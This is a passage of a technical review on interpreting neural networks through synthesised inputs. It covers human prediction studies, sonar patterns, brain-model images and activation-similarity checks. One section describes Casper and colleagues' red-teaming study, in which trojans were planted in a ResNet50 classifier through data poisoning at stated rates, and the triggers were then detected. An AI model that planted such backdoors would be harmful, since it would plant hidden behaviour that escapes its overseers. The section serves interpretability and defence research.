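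Another way is to synthesise several images together and add a diversity term to the objective. For each image, the method first computes a table G with an entry for every pair of filters i and j in a layer:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ (response of filter i) × (response of filter j)

The sum runs over all positions in the image. The diversity term is the negative of the sum of the cosines between the tables of different images, so maximising it makes the tables less similar.

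For example, suppose an image has two positions and is passed through two filters. In image A, both filters respond with 1 at the first position and 0 at the second, so all four entries of G are 1. Image B has these responses at the opposite positions, so its G is the same and its cosine with A is 1. In image C, the first filter responds with 1 only at the first position, and the second filter only at the second. Its G has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its cosine with A is 0.71. Changing which features occur together therefore counts as variety under this measure, while moving an object does not.

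Requiring the synthesised images to differ from one another can add unrelated details, such as eyes, and the differences need not follow natural categories. For a unit that responded to balls, the method produced several kinds of ball but did not separate them cleanly.

More restarts make the search less likely to miss a facet. If 10% of starting points lead to a certain facet, five runs will miss it 59% of the time and twenty runs 12% of the time. Dissimilar patterns from different runs suggest several facets if their responses are similar, but a much lower response may only mean that the search got stuck.

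### Units with no single meaning and pictures with no clear content

Sometimes the facets have nothing in common. Another GoogLeNet unit responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, so a single synthesised image of a cat would have made it look like a cat detector. Class outputs are less prone to this because training ties each one to a label, but unrelated features can still raise the same class score.

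Szokalski and Modrzejewski ran into both problems in their 2026 study of Stable Diffusion, the image generator whose "diagonal strokes" feature came up earlier. The generator removes noise over many time steps, so for each channel or feature they synthesised images separately for up to three steps where it was most often among the most active. One raw channel gave butterfly shapes at one step and noise at the other two. The channel's activation peaked at 11.7, compared with 2.5 to 3.5 in normal use, but the noise still changed with the random seed, so a strong response doesn't guarantee an informative image.

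Features separated out by a second network were usually clearer, but one showed a human figure at two time steps and nearly plain images at the third. Its activation at the third step was only 1.8, compared with 6.7 and 3.4 at the other two. The plain images resembled the search's starting image, so they are weak evidence about the feature.

An unclear picture may also result from the settings. One feature first produced a muddy, crowd-like texture. With stronger random shifts, rotations and scalings, it produced cables, which also appeared in the dataset examples. Szokalski and Modrzejewski interpret this as an escape from a poor local maximum, which is plausible. But if an investigator changes the settings until the picture matches the dataset examples, the match is no longer independent evidence for that interpretation of the feature.

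While preparing the starting images, they also found a misleading house-like structure in one channel's image. The same structure appeared for unrelated channels whenever they used the same random seed, so it came from the seed. Someone who looked only at that channel would have had no reason to doubt the structure.

### How well people predict from synthesised images

Several groups have measured whether synthesised images help people predict what a network does. Most of their participants tried to predict the behaviour of internal units rather than class outputs.

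Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants two photographs and asked which one activated a GoogLeNet unit more strongly. As a guide, they saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, which were either natural photographs or images synthesised with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

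In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave 323 online participants a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy in both tasks.

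| Task | No guide | Synthesised guide | Natural guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first experiment | Close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Two photographs, second experiment | | 72% | 91% |
| Two photographs, one guide image | | 64% | 73% |
| Two covered copies | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

In the first task, synthesised images clearly helped participants, but photographs helped more. Participants shown photographs were also more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

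Photographs might have an unfair advantage as a guide to other photographs, but Borowski and colleagues argue that this is the right test because people want explanations of how a network handles natural inputs. I find their argument convincing for most uses, though it would not apply to someone studying how a network handles unusual inputs.

The second task more directly tests the main argument for optimisation, that it separates what causes a response from what accompanies it. If it does, people who have seen synthesised images should be better at judging which part of a photograph matters. They were no better than people who had seen photographs, and seeing both kinds of image did not help further. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden gave 63%, and the synthesised images improved on that by only about 4 points. The squares had a fixed size, so they could not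 cover every feature precisely, which may have hidden a larger benefit.

The results are similar for other networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. Natural examples helped participants more than synthesised images did for every network. Synthesised images from an adversarially trained ResNet50 helped significantly more than those from the ordinary version, but still less than natural examples.

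All these photographs came from the extremes of a unit's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also used slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation. With these, accuracy with synthesised images fell almost to 50%. People had learned something about what drives a unit to its maximum, but very little about its ordinary behaviour.

Newer synthesis methods may do better. In the MACO study described earlier, the images helped people choose between partly covered copies of an image. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that the units in that study came from the output layer. This makes the result more relevant to classes but harder to interpret, because participants who recognise a zebra in the synthesised image can choose the copy that shows more of the zebra without learning anything particular to the network.

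The same concern applies to the study by Görgün and colleagues, whose participants rated how well an image fitted a given word, compared images for internal units with photographs, and described images in their own words. These tasks measure how recognisable an image is, but none required participants to predict what the network would do with a new input.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 2026) found a flaw in the two-photograph task. They replaced the strongly activating guide images with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have been guessing, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could rule out the wrong photograph because it resembled the weakly activating guide images.

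Earlier scores of 83% and 80% for these two networks are therefore about 23 and 26 points above what uninformative images achieve, so the network with the lower score has the larger margin. The flaw probably does not explain why photographs did better than synthesised images, since Borowski and colleagues also found that advantage when they left out the weakly activating images.

Colin and colleagues replaced the task with two others, in which participants either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active or described the feature in words. Participants were shown a synthesised image together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active, so the results do not isolate the effect of the synthesised image. They do show that confidence is a poor guide to understanding. Participants were more confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features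 than in those of the other five networks' features, but they scored lowest at locating DINOv2's features, and their descriptions of them agreed least.

These studies all used images. Most people are less familiar with waveforms, so there is little reason to expect readers to interpret synthesised signals better without practice.

### A procedure for reading a pattern

Knowing the class label can bias readers towards seeing that class in the pattern. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias when researchers name a concept before training a classifier to find it. The following procedure is meant to catch wrong readings by testing them in several ways.

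1. **Restart the search.** Run it from about twenty starting points with the same settings. Keep every result whose response is close to the best, and group the results by appearance. With scattering coefficients, treat a signal and its negative as the same result. A detail that appears in only one run should not be part of the reading.

2. **Put the rival classes side by side.** Synthesise an input for each rival with the same seeds and settings. A detail that appears for every class probably comes from the seed, the penalty or the learned prior. Compute all the class scores for each result too, to see whether the target's score rose or the rivals' scores fell.

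3. **Compare with natural examples.** Include examples with moderate responses as well as the strongest ones. For each part of the pattern, check whether real members of the class differ from other inputs in that respect. If they don't, it may be a suppressor, and the reading should describe it as something the model uses and not as something the class contains.

4. **State a prediction before checking it.** It should be one that a competing reading would get wrong. For the GoogLeNet unit above, "dogs' heads" and "fur" make different predictions for a close-up of fur without eyes. Write down which of two new inputs will get the higher response, for ten or more pairs, and only then run the model.

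Someone guessing at random would still get eight or more of ten predictions right about 5% of the time. A better comparison than chance is a second person who makes predictions for the same pairs without seeing the synthesised input. In the study with covered photographs, people who had not seen the synthesised input were right 60% of the time, so someone who scores 60% on such a task after seeing it has learned nothing measurable from it.

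## Trying the method where the right answer is known

Researchers have tested interpretations of synthesised patterns in three kinds of cases where the answer is known. They have simulated signals whose physics they understand, studied brain regions with well-documented preferences, and planted features in a classifier and asked people to find them.

### Echoes from simulated objects

The aim of Weber's sonar study was to recognise unexploded munitions on the seabed from the echo of a short ping. In the simulated version, the object is a flat shape with a chosen internal speed of sound, surrounded by water in which sound travels at 1,503 m/s. The receiver moves along a 12-metre rail about 10 metres away. The simulation is two-dimensional, has no sea floor and treats the object as a fluid.

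Part of the ping bounces off the front of the object. The rest enters, bounces off the back and returns later, though some of it reflects back inside and makes the trip again. If D is the object's thickness and c₁ its internal speed of sound, the echoes are 2D/c₁ apart. For an object one metre thick, that is 1 millisecond at 2,000 m/s and 0.8 milliseconds at 2,500 m/s. The slower material should therefore produce later and more widely spaced echoes, with more energy at low frequencies.

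Weber's formulas also predict the echoes' strength. If the object is one metre thick and as dense as water, the second echo at 2,000 m/s is 98% as strong as the first, and the third is 14% as strong as the second. At 2,500 m/s the figures are 94% and 25%, so the echoes fade more slowly. The formulas assume that sound travels straight through and back, which is reasonable for the long side of a rectangle but crude for a triangle.

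Weber compared a Lasso-penalised logistic regression on scattering coefficients with the same classifier on Fourier magnitudes. The test added noise with about a third of the signal's power and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The finer transform has more closely spaced wavelets than the coarser one.

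| Simulated task | Fourier magnitudes | Coarser scattering | Finer scattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, 2,000 or 2,500 m/s | 0.99284 | 0.97778 | 0.99994 |
| Triangle or shark fin, both 2,000 m/s | 0.775 | 0.886 | 0.998 |

The Fourier magnitudes do well on speed, as expected, because the spacing of the echoes shows up directly as frequency, but they do less well on shape.

Weber also used recordings of real objects, partly buried in mud under about 8 metres of water. Scattering separated munitions and replicas from other objects, such as a rock and a scuba tank, with an AUC of 0.9487, against 0.8186 for Fourier magnitudes. There were only 14 objects. If individual recordings were randomly assigned to the training and test halves, the same objects appeared in both, and the AUC is weak evidence of how well the classifier would recognise new munitions. Weber synthesised patterns only for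 the simulated tasks.

### What the sonar patterns looked like

Weber obtained the patterns by pseudo-inversion, using the classifier's weights as targets. Maximising the weighted sum of the coefficients gives a pattern for 2,000 m/s, and minimising it gives one for 2,500 m/s. Weber describes these classifiers as having two wavelet layers, but the finer transform had three, so the near-perfect scores may not come from the classifiers used to make the patterns.

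The weights agreed with the physics before any search. The most important first-order coefficient for 2,000 m/s was one step later in time and one step lower in frequency than the one for 2,500 m/s.

The pattern for 2,000 m/s had mostly low frequencies. It began with noise, followed by a pulse, a gap and trailing oscillations, which is roughly the order of events in a real echo. In real echoes the oscillations die away, but in the pattern they continued to the end. Weber attributes this to the large variation in when echoes arrive.

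This is a partial success that could have been much stronger. The physics predicts the gap's length as well as its presence, but Weber never compares the predicted length with the length the search found. Readers can't easily make the comparison themselves, because the plots label times in hundreds of milliseconds while the simulated echoes are about one millisecond apart. The axis presumably assumes a nominal sampling rate. A convincing test would repeat the search for objects of several thicknesses and check whether the gap grows in proportion.

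The pattern for 2,500 m/s contained so much high-frequency energy that its waveform was unreadable. A plot of the pattern's strength at each time and frequency showed somewhat more, including a gap. With a blank signal, the classifier's constant alone gives 2,500 m/s a probability of about 88%, so the classifier can reach this answer without positive evidence, as with the bell earlier.

The shape patterns were harder still to interpret, and there was no simple formula to check them against, because sound bounces around inside a triangle in complicated ways. The shark fin's pattern stayed above zero throughout, with a dip where echoes usually arrive and a sharp peak after it. The triangle's pattern oscillated at a lower frequency in part of the same period. Weber takes the shark fin's pattern as a sign that its echoes are more positive on average and have sharper transitions. Randomly chosen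 shark-fin echoes do show somewhat shorter, sharper troughs, but they also swing below zero, unlike the pattern, so the pattern alone gives a poor idea of the echo.

### Why distant coefficients grew

Some of the sonar patterns' largest coefficients had zero weight in the classifier because important weights of opposite sign were on almost identical paths. In the shape classifier, for example, the search had to raise the coefficient with first and second frequencies of 12.3 Hz and 13.8 Hz while lowering the one with frequencies of 12.3 Hz and 15.5 Hz.

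This example reuses the two overlapping filters from earlier. The target coefficient is |0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂|, its neighbour is |0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂|, and a more distant coefficient is |−0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂|. All signals have length 1.

| Objective | Best signal | Target | Neighbour | Distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the target | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Raise the target and lower the neighbour | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | 0 | 1 |

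Almost everything that excites the target also excites its neighbour. The search can therefore suppress the neighbour only by losing most of the target's response and using the small part of the signal space that the two don't share. The distant coefficient responds strongly there, and the objective doesn't penalise that response because the coefficient's weight is zero.

The signal (−0.6, 0.8) still correctly solves the problem the search was given, but it misleads readers who assume the classifier must use its most prominent feature. Penalising the distant coefficients as well is not an easy fix, because a similar penalty badly distorted Weber's pattern for an ordinary wavelet coefficient.

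### Brain regions with known preferences

Decades of neuroscience experiments have established what several parts of the visual cortex respond to, which provides a different kind of known answer. Bladon and Bent's 2026 study, whose face-like images came up at the start, tested whether images synthesised using a model called TRIBE v2 would show what these areas are known to respond to. TRIBE v2 predicts brain-scan responses at about 20,000 points on the cortex from the internal activations of V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video.

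Bladon and Bent maximised the mean predicted response in one region minus the mean over the rest of the cortex. Without the subtraction, the images tended to excite many regions at once. Bladon and Bent used the same settings for all seven regions, with five random starts for each. They did not use an image generator, which might have supplied a face by itself.

The table lists five of the regions. The last two columns show the predicted response to the strongest synthesised image and the average predicted response to five images of random noise.

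| Region | Known preference | Synthesised images | Response | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small oriented edges | Dense fields of small edges | 0.155 | −0.024 |
| V4 | Curves, shape fragments, colour | Curves two to three times as large | 0.292 | 0.044 |
| MT | Motion | Streaks, as in a long-exposure photograph | 0.490 | −0.210 |
| Fusiform face area | Faces | Eyes, noses and mouths | 0.339 | −0.020 |
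| Parahippocampal place area | Scenes and layouts | Parallel straight lines | 0.266 | 0.029 |

The images for V2 and V3 fell between those for V1 and V4. MT gave the most surprising result, because the search could produce only still images. Bladon and Bent suggest that V-JEPA 2 learned from video to detect signs of motion that are visible in a single frame. MT's gain over noise was large partly because noise pushed its predicted response well below zero.

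As a further control, Bladon and Bent computed each image's effect on all seven regions. The face and place images separated cleanly, and each lowered the other region's response below zero. But the image for V3 drove V4 harder than V3 (0.251 against 0.179). They call this the only case where the target was not the most active region, but in their figures the image for V2 also drove V1 slightly harder than V2 (0.158 against 0.138). Neither case is surprising, since early visual regions have similar preferences, but together they mean the method distinguished five of the seven regions.

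Bladon and Bent also compared the synthesised face image with natural references. A photograph of a face gave a predicted response of 0.080 and a line drawing 0.039, far below the synthesised image's 0.339. Among the synthesised images, a stronger response did not reliably mean a clearer face. The strongest of the five runs was not obviously the most face-like, and a colour version reached 0.343 with a layer of fine texture over the face. They therefore advise choosing representative images by eye from several runs. They selected images for their own figure this way, replacing one of the face images with the clearest face the method had ever produced.

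Choosing by eye works when the investigator knows what the region prefers, but it invites confirmation bias. The place area shows how much the known answer helps. Straight lines are compatible with buildings and rooms, but hardly anyone would infer "places" from them, and Bladon and Bent decline to. A fairer test would ask people to match the unlabelled images to a list of the regions' preferences.

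### Showing the images to the neurons

TRIBE v2 is a model of the brain, so the inputs that produce its strongest responses could differ from those that produce the brain's. *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, by Walker, Sinz and colleagues, describes a two-day test on living neurons in the visual cortex of mice.

1. On the first day, the researchers showed a mouse natural images and recorded its neurons with a microscope that detects calcium, a marker of neural activity.
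2. They trained a network to predict the responses. It had three convolutional layers shared by all the neurons, followed by a separate linear layer for each neuron.
3. Overnight, they synthesised the image that the network predicted would excite each chosen neuron most.
4. On the second day, they showed these images to the same neurons.

The synthesised images drove the neurons significantly better than control images did. Many of the synthesised images had complex features of kinds common in natural scenes, which contradicts the textbook view that neurons in V1 prefer simpler Gabor patterns (striped patches that fade out at the edges).

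This makes known preferences harder to use as a standard. If Walker and colleagues had judged their images by resemblance to Gabor patterns, they would have counted a correct result as a failure. They had to measure the neurons' responses to find out that the result was correct.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, did a similar experiment on V4 in monkeys. Their images pushed the firing of targeted sites beyond naturally occurring levels. They also tried to control groups of sites independently, which worked better than any earlier method but was, in their words, "not yet perfect". Independent control is a harder test because the image must excite some sites without exciting others that have similar preferences, much as with the opposing weights in the sonar classifier.

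A strong measured response shows that the model predicted the neuron well at an extreme input, even if nobody understands the image. The researchers made this point in Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, describing the models as useful "whether you understand how the model works or not".

A single best image also doesn't show which other images would excite the neuron just as much. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* addresses this by studying which changes to an image leave a neuron's response intact. It uses the same two-stage experiment, starting from 5,100 natural images.

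### Features planted in an image classifier

An investigator who trains a classifier to make a particular mistake knows what there is to find. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 such mistakes, called trojans, in a ResNet50 image classifier. Each trojan linked a trigger to an unrelated class. There were three kinds of trojan, with four of each.

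- **Patches.** A small picture, such as a smiley face, pasted anywhere in a photograph makes the network answer "bullfrog".
- **Styles.** Redrawing the whole photograph in the texture of, say, elephant skin makes the network answer "ice cream".
- **Natural objects.** A photograph that happens to contain a fork makes the network answer "cicada".

The researchers planted the trojans by training the network further on data in which about one image in 3,000 was altered for each patch or style. For natural objects, they changed only the labels, on about one photograph in 1,500. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points. The patches and styles changed the network's answer in 82% to 100% of test images, and the natural objects did so in 31% to 43%.

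Nine methods produced images for each trojan. Some used ordinary feature visualisation to maximise either the class score or the activation of internal units that raise it. Others optimised a patch so that pasting it into many different photographs would make the network predict the target class. Casper and colleagues recruited 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. Participants tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

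| Method | All 12 | Patches | Styles | Natural objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class score, Fourier encoding | 12% | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| Internal units, Fourier encoding | 12% | 11% | 18% | 7% |
| TABOR (search for a small trigger) | 18% | 20% | 27% | 9% |
| Internal units, network encoding | 24% | 29% | 10% | 33% |
| Patch, optimised pixel by pixel | 30% | 48% | 18% | 25% |
| Class score, network encoding | 37% | 62% | 6% | 45% |
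| Natural patches resembling synthesised ones | 39% | 29% | 10% | 77% |
| Patch from a retrained generator | 42% | 42% | 13% | 71% |
| Patch from a generator with altered activations | 47% | 51% | 12% | 80% |
| All nine together | 49% | 58% | 8% | 81% |

The two class-score methods maximise the same quantity in the same network but encode the image differently. One searches over the image's waves, and the other searches over a small network that generates the image. That difference alone raised the success rate from 12% to 37%, and from 12% to 97% for the smiley face. This strongly supports the earlier suspicion that the constraint can matter more than the objective.

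Methods that insert a patch into other photographs have a different advantage, because the patch has to change the network's answer for photographs of other things, and a fork is one way to do that. Maximising the cicada score alone may just produce a picture of a cicada, since a network that labels forks as cicadas still recognises real cicadas. The best methods combined the patch objective with an image generator, which can readily draw whole objects.

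Triggers that the network had learned more firmly were not always easier for people to find. The elephant-skin style worked on every test image and the natural objects worked on fewer than half, yet people found the objects far more often. A style is spread across the whole image, whereas most of these methods draw a single patch or object. The comparison is imperfect because people chose between words for natural objects but between reference pictures for patches and styles.

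The faces from TRIBE v2 and the planted sandwiches and apples were compact things with familiar names, and the search could draw them. In both cases the reader also had a good idea of the possible answers. The low-frequency echo is a less familiar pattern, and Weber could recognise it because he already knew from the physics what to expect. Someone looking for an unknown flaw has no list of eight options to choose from.

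### When the images pointed to the wrong answer

If an image is uninformative, people should have to guess, and about 12 or 13 in 100 should choose correctly. Some of the images led to fewer correct answers than that. Only 1 person in 100 identified the fork from the retrained generator's patches, compared with 90 in 100 from patches optimised pixel by pixel. The generator's images must have looked more like one of the wrong options. For the four styles, people who saw the output of all nine methods were right only 8% of the time.

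This is hard to guard against because readers can't tell from a misleading image that it is misleading. Using several methods sometimes helps. The group that saw all nine sets found the fork 88% of the time. But adding methods can also make a good clue less useful. For the planted strawberry, that group scored 35%, while people who saw only the retrained generator's patches scored 69%. Overall, the combined set was not significantly better than the best single method.

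Casper and colleagues also tried to replace the participants with CLIP, the network that matches images with text. Its average confidence in the right answer was between 6% and 21%, depending on the method, so people remained the better judges. Attribution methods, which highlight the important pixels in an image, did poorly on a related task, even though they started from photographs that already contained the planted patch. Only one of the 16 tested consistently matched the patch's location better than a simple edge detector. That method covers parts of the image and measures the change.

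A competition in 2024 used the same trojans. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries. The winner further refined the retrained generator and set a new record, and the runner-up used a diffusion model. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) nevertheless concludes that helping people diagnose trojans reliably with such tools is challenging.

Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024) offers some evidence of how the task would go without multiple choice, because it captions each set of images. The captions for the fork and the donut name those objects, and the caption for the sandwich mentions a hamburger. The caption for the apple describes someone holding "a blue and green object", so a reader who relied on it would have had little chance of identifying the apple.

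Planted trojans may be easier to find than flaws that arise on their own, because the training that plants them strongly links the trigger to the classifier's answer. The natural-patch method provides some evidence on ordinary flaws. It synthesises ten patches, uses the classifier's internal activations to compare them with 265,457 pieces of real photographs, and tests the closest matches by pasting them into other images. Earlier researchers had reported nine cases in which pasting one natural object into a photograph fools an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The method found working patches for all nine, and most resembled the known ones.

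It did much worse when the two classes were unrelated. Casper and colleagues tried to make the classifier label photographs of clothing as traffic objects, such as a fire engine or a street sign. The synthesised patches usually succeeded on more than half of the photographs. Only one of the 1,000 natural patches chosen for their similarity to the synthesised ones did so. The synthesised patches must therefore have contained something effective that the natural ones lacked, and a person describing what they see in the synthesised patches could easily leave it out.

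## Testing whether the pattern explains how ordinary inputs are handled

A network can give a synthesised image a high class score through processing that it never uses for photographs. The image may then be a poor guide to how the network handles ordinary inputs, even if it shows a recognisable object. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in processing by comparing activations inside a network. They also proved a limit on what can be learned about a function from the inputs that maximise and minimise it.

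### Comparing activations layer by layer

Photographs of one class share features, such as paws in photographs of cats, so they should activate some of the same intermediate units. If a synthesised cat image explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate those units too. Geirhos and colleagues turned this into a four-step check.

1. For a chosen class, collect photographs that the network classifies correctly, photographs of other classes, and several images synthesised for the class.
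2. Run every image through the network and record the activations in each layer.
3. In each layer, compute the average rank correlation between photographs of the same class, between photographs of different classes, and between the class's photographs and its synthesised images.
4. Rescale the average for the synthesised images so that 0 is the different-class average and 1 is the same-class average.

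Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the units, from least to most active, for two images. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table gives an invented example for a layer of five units.

| Image | Activations | Rank correlation with the first cat |
|---|---|---|
| First cat photograph | 8, 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second cat photograph | 6, 7, 2, 1, 0 | 0.9 |
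| Aeroplane photograph | 2, 9, 0, 1, 4 | 0.1 |
| Synthesised cat | 90, 5, 30, 60, 20 | 0.3 |

The synthesised cat scores (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. Its much larger activations do not lower its score, because only their order matters. This is useful because Borowski and colleagues found that synthesised images almost always activated units about ten times as strongly as natural images did.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the check to Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet, using the synthesis method from *Feature Visualization*. They studied the output layer because each unit there represents a known class. The network has 138 layers and sub-layers, and they estimated that comparing every pair of test photographs from different classes would take about 1,800 years. So they picked ten classes at random, synthesised ten images for each, and compared only a sample of the pairs.

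Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the synthesised images scored close to 0, meaning that a class's photographs resembled its own synthesised images about as little as they resembled photographs of other classes. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other measures, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, gave the same result.

The rise near the output is weak evidence that the network processes synthesised and ordinary images in the same way. The search increases the activation of the class's output unit, so the layers just before it must produce the activations that unit responds to, however the image produces them.

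Low scores in the earliest layers are not very damaging either. Units there respond to edges and colours, and two cats may share hardly more of these than a cat and an aeroplane do. If the same-class average were 0.22 and the different-class average 0.20, a change of 0.01 would move the score by half the scale. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where this gap was below 0.01, and they accept that a synthesised image may have different low-level features. The middle layers matter more, because a useful picture of a cat should at least share parts of objects with real cats.

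The correlation also compares activations position by position, so two photographs with a cat in different places score as less similar than they should. The largest layer has 802,816 activation values, from 64 filters at each of 112 by 112 positions. The same-class baseline only partly corrects for this, because photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, while a synthesised image may scatter several copies over the whole area. Averaging each filter over all positions before comparing would show how much of the gap comes from layout.

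### What a low score can mean

A reviewer asked whether the synthesised images did badly because they are unlike the training data. To check, Geirhos and colleagues tested two other collections of images. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the same classes, on which standard models are about 10–15% less accurate, and NINCO has only classes absent from ImageNet. In all but the last few layers, images of the same class within each collection still resembled one another far more than the synthesised images resembled ImageNet photographs. Being unlike the training data therefore does not seem to explain the result, unless the synthesised images are much more unusual than anything in NINCO.

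This control does not quite match the original comparison, which pairs a synthesised image with an ordinary photograph. In the control, both images in each pair came from the same unfamiliar collection. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer match, since only one image in each pair would be unusual.

Excessive activation is another possible cause, but stopping the search early does not solve the problem. Borowski and colleagues stopped when the synthesised images reached the activation of natural ones. These images had low contrast, looked no more natural, and contained hardly any meaningful features. By contrast, the guided diffusion images of Zhou and colleagues were clear at roughly the activation of the four photographs that activated the unit most strongly. An image can therefore be readable at a natural level of activation, but matching the target unit's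 activation does not guarantee natural activations in earlier layers.

An image can also score low because it isolates what the network responds to. Suppose most photographs of cows contain grass, sky and a fence, and the network's "cow" output depends only on the grass. An image that isolates the cause would show only grass. It would score below 1 because it would leave the units for cows, sky and fences inactive.

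This is the advantage that *Feature Visualization* claims for optimisation, but it can hardly account for scores near 0, because grass alone should still resemble photographs of cows more than most photographs of aeroplanes do. The test with partly covered photographs does not support it either, since Zimmermann and colleagues found that even blurred images helped people about as much as synthesised ones.

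### Why a high score is not enough

Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting an image. Their example is a network trained on photographs in which all cows stand on grass. If a unit responds only to grass and its synthesised image shows realistic cows on grass, the image passes the check even though the cows are irrelevant to the unit. Any real photograph of the class passes for the same reason.

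Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL, a method that matches the activations of real photographs, on the mushroom class "agaric", with and without weighting each activation by its relevance to the class. With the weighting, the image concentrated on the cap and the colour of the spores and largely left out the rest of the mushroom. They describe a trade-off between an image that people understand easily and one that is faithful to the model's reasoning. The complete mushroom would probably do better on the activation check, even though the cap is closer to what the network uses, so the check is more useful for identifying bad images than for choosing between good ones.

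### Methods that stay close to natural activations

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) uses a version of the same check to evaluate a new method. The search starts from a photograph x₀ and maximises

r(τ(x)) − λ‖a(τ(x)) − a(τ(x₀))‖

Here r is the response under study, a(·) is the list of activations in a chosen layer, and τ is a random crop with added noise, the same for both images. The second term penalises changes in how the network processes the photograph. The search added faint patterns over the whole image when the penalty was on pixels instead, and distorted the photograph when it was on a very deep layer. Penalising changes in early layers worked best, and the search then mostly strengthened details already in the photograph.

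Ordinary synthesised images also did badly when the check used Pearson correlation. The accentuated images correlated with photographs of their class more strongly than those photographs correlated with one another, so *Feature Accentuation* calls them "supernatural".

An image that scores higher than real photographs may be unusually typical of its class without being a more faithful explanation. Suppose half the variation in a photograph's activations is common to the class and half is particular to that photograph. Two photographs from the class then have a correlation of 0.5, but an image with only the common part has a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with each of them.

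The method also has an advantage on this test because it starts from a photograph and its objective penalises unnatural activations. This does not guarantee good scores, however. A very large λ gave excellent scores in early layers but worse ones in later layers, and with λ at zero the activations drifted towards those of ordinary synthesised images. An intermediate value worked best.

A synthesised image can mislead even when it produces natural activations. When the search started from a photograph of an iguana and maximised the score for "school bus", it changed the photograph greatly. A viewer might conclude that the network had detected something like a school bus in the original photograph, although "school bus" was among the classes that the photograph suppressed most. *Feature Accentuation* therefore adds an attribution map, which hides the changes wherever the original photograph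 did not contribute to the response.

A test with people gave only weak support. Participants saw an explanation of why a photograph activated a unit, then chose which of two similar photographs would activate it too. The researchers picked photographs that the network represented differently from the unit's strongest dataset examples. Accuracy was 50.3% with no explanation, 55.9% with dataset examples and 58.4% with accentuated images. *Feature Accentuation* reports a significant advantage (p = 0.021), but each average has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 2.5-point lead of accentuated images over dataset examples could easily be chance.

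VITAL optimises something even closer to what the check measures, so a good score would be expected and reveal little. Comparing the classifier's outputs is still informative. Görgün and colleagues list a ResNet50's two most probable classes for two examples.

| Image | Made for "tiger" | Made for "Maltese dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | Tiger 0.863, tiger cat 0.136 | Maltese dog 0.976, Lhasa 0.015 |
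| MACO | Tiger 0.575, apiary 0.162 | Silky terrier 0.413, coral reef 0.200 |
| DeepInversion | Tiger 0.998, tiger cat 0.001 | Maltese dog 0.999, Lhasa 0.000 |
| VITAL | Tiger 0.861, tiger cat 0.138 | Maltese dog 0.980, Lhasa 0.011 |

For a photograph of a tiger, the classifier's second most probable class is another striped cat. For MACO's tiger image it is an apiary, so that image must contain evidence that tiger photographs do not. VITAL's images reproduce the natural probabilities almost exactly. DeepInversion's have the right runner-up classes, but the classifier is overconfident on them. This comparison covers only two classes, but it is quick to repeat and does not require recording internal activations.

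For 90 internal units, Görgün and colleagues also compared synthesised images with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. The synthesised image produced the higher activation in 56% of pairs for VITAL, 31% for the Fourier method and 26% for MACO. These figures are hard to reconcile with the tenfold excess that Borowski and colleagues measured, since the Fourier method and MACO explicitly maximise the activation. The networks and settings differed, and some of the searches may have stopped far from a good maximum, so the comparison may understate how strongly the older methods can activate a unit.

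### Predicting a function from its extremes

Geirhos and colleagues proved a limit that better images would not remove, because they assume an ideal search. This search finds the true maximum and minimum of a function f, whose input numbers and output all lie between 0 and 1, and reports the location and value of each. They count someone as understanding f if that person can use these locations and values to predict f(x) for a new input x. They consider predicting f(x) exactly, predicting it within a given error, and predicting only whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

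Guessing the midpoint between the two values for every input is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no method of prediction can guarantee a smaller error, even if we know that f is a neural network, is made of linear pieces, or never decreases as its inputs rise. For every such f and every rule that turns the four facts into predictions, there is another function f′ of the same kind with the same four facts for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range at some input.

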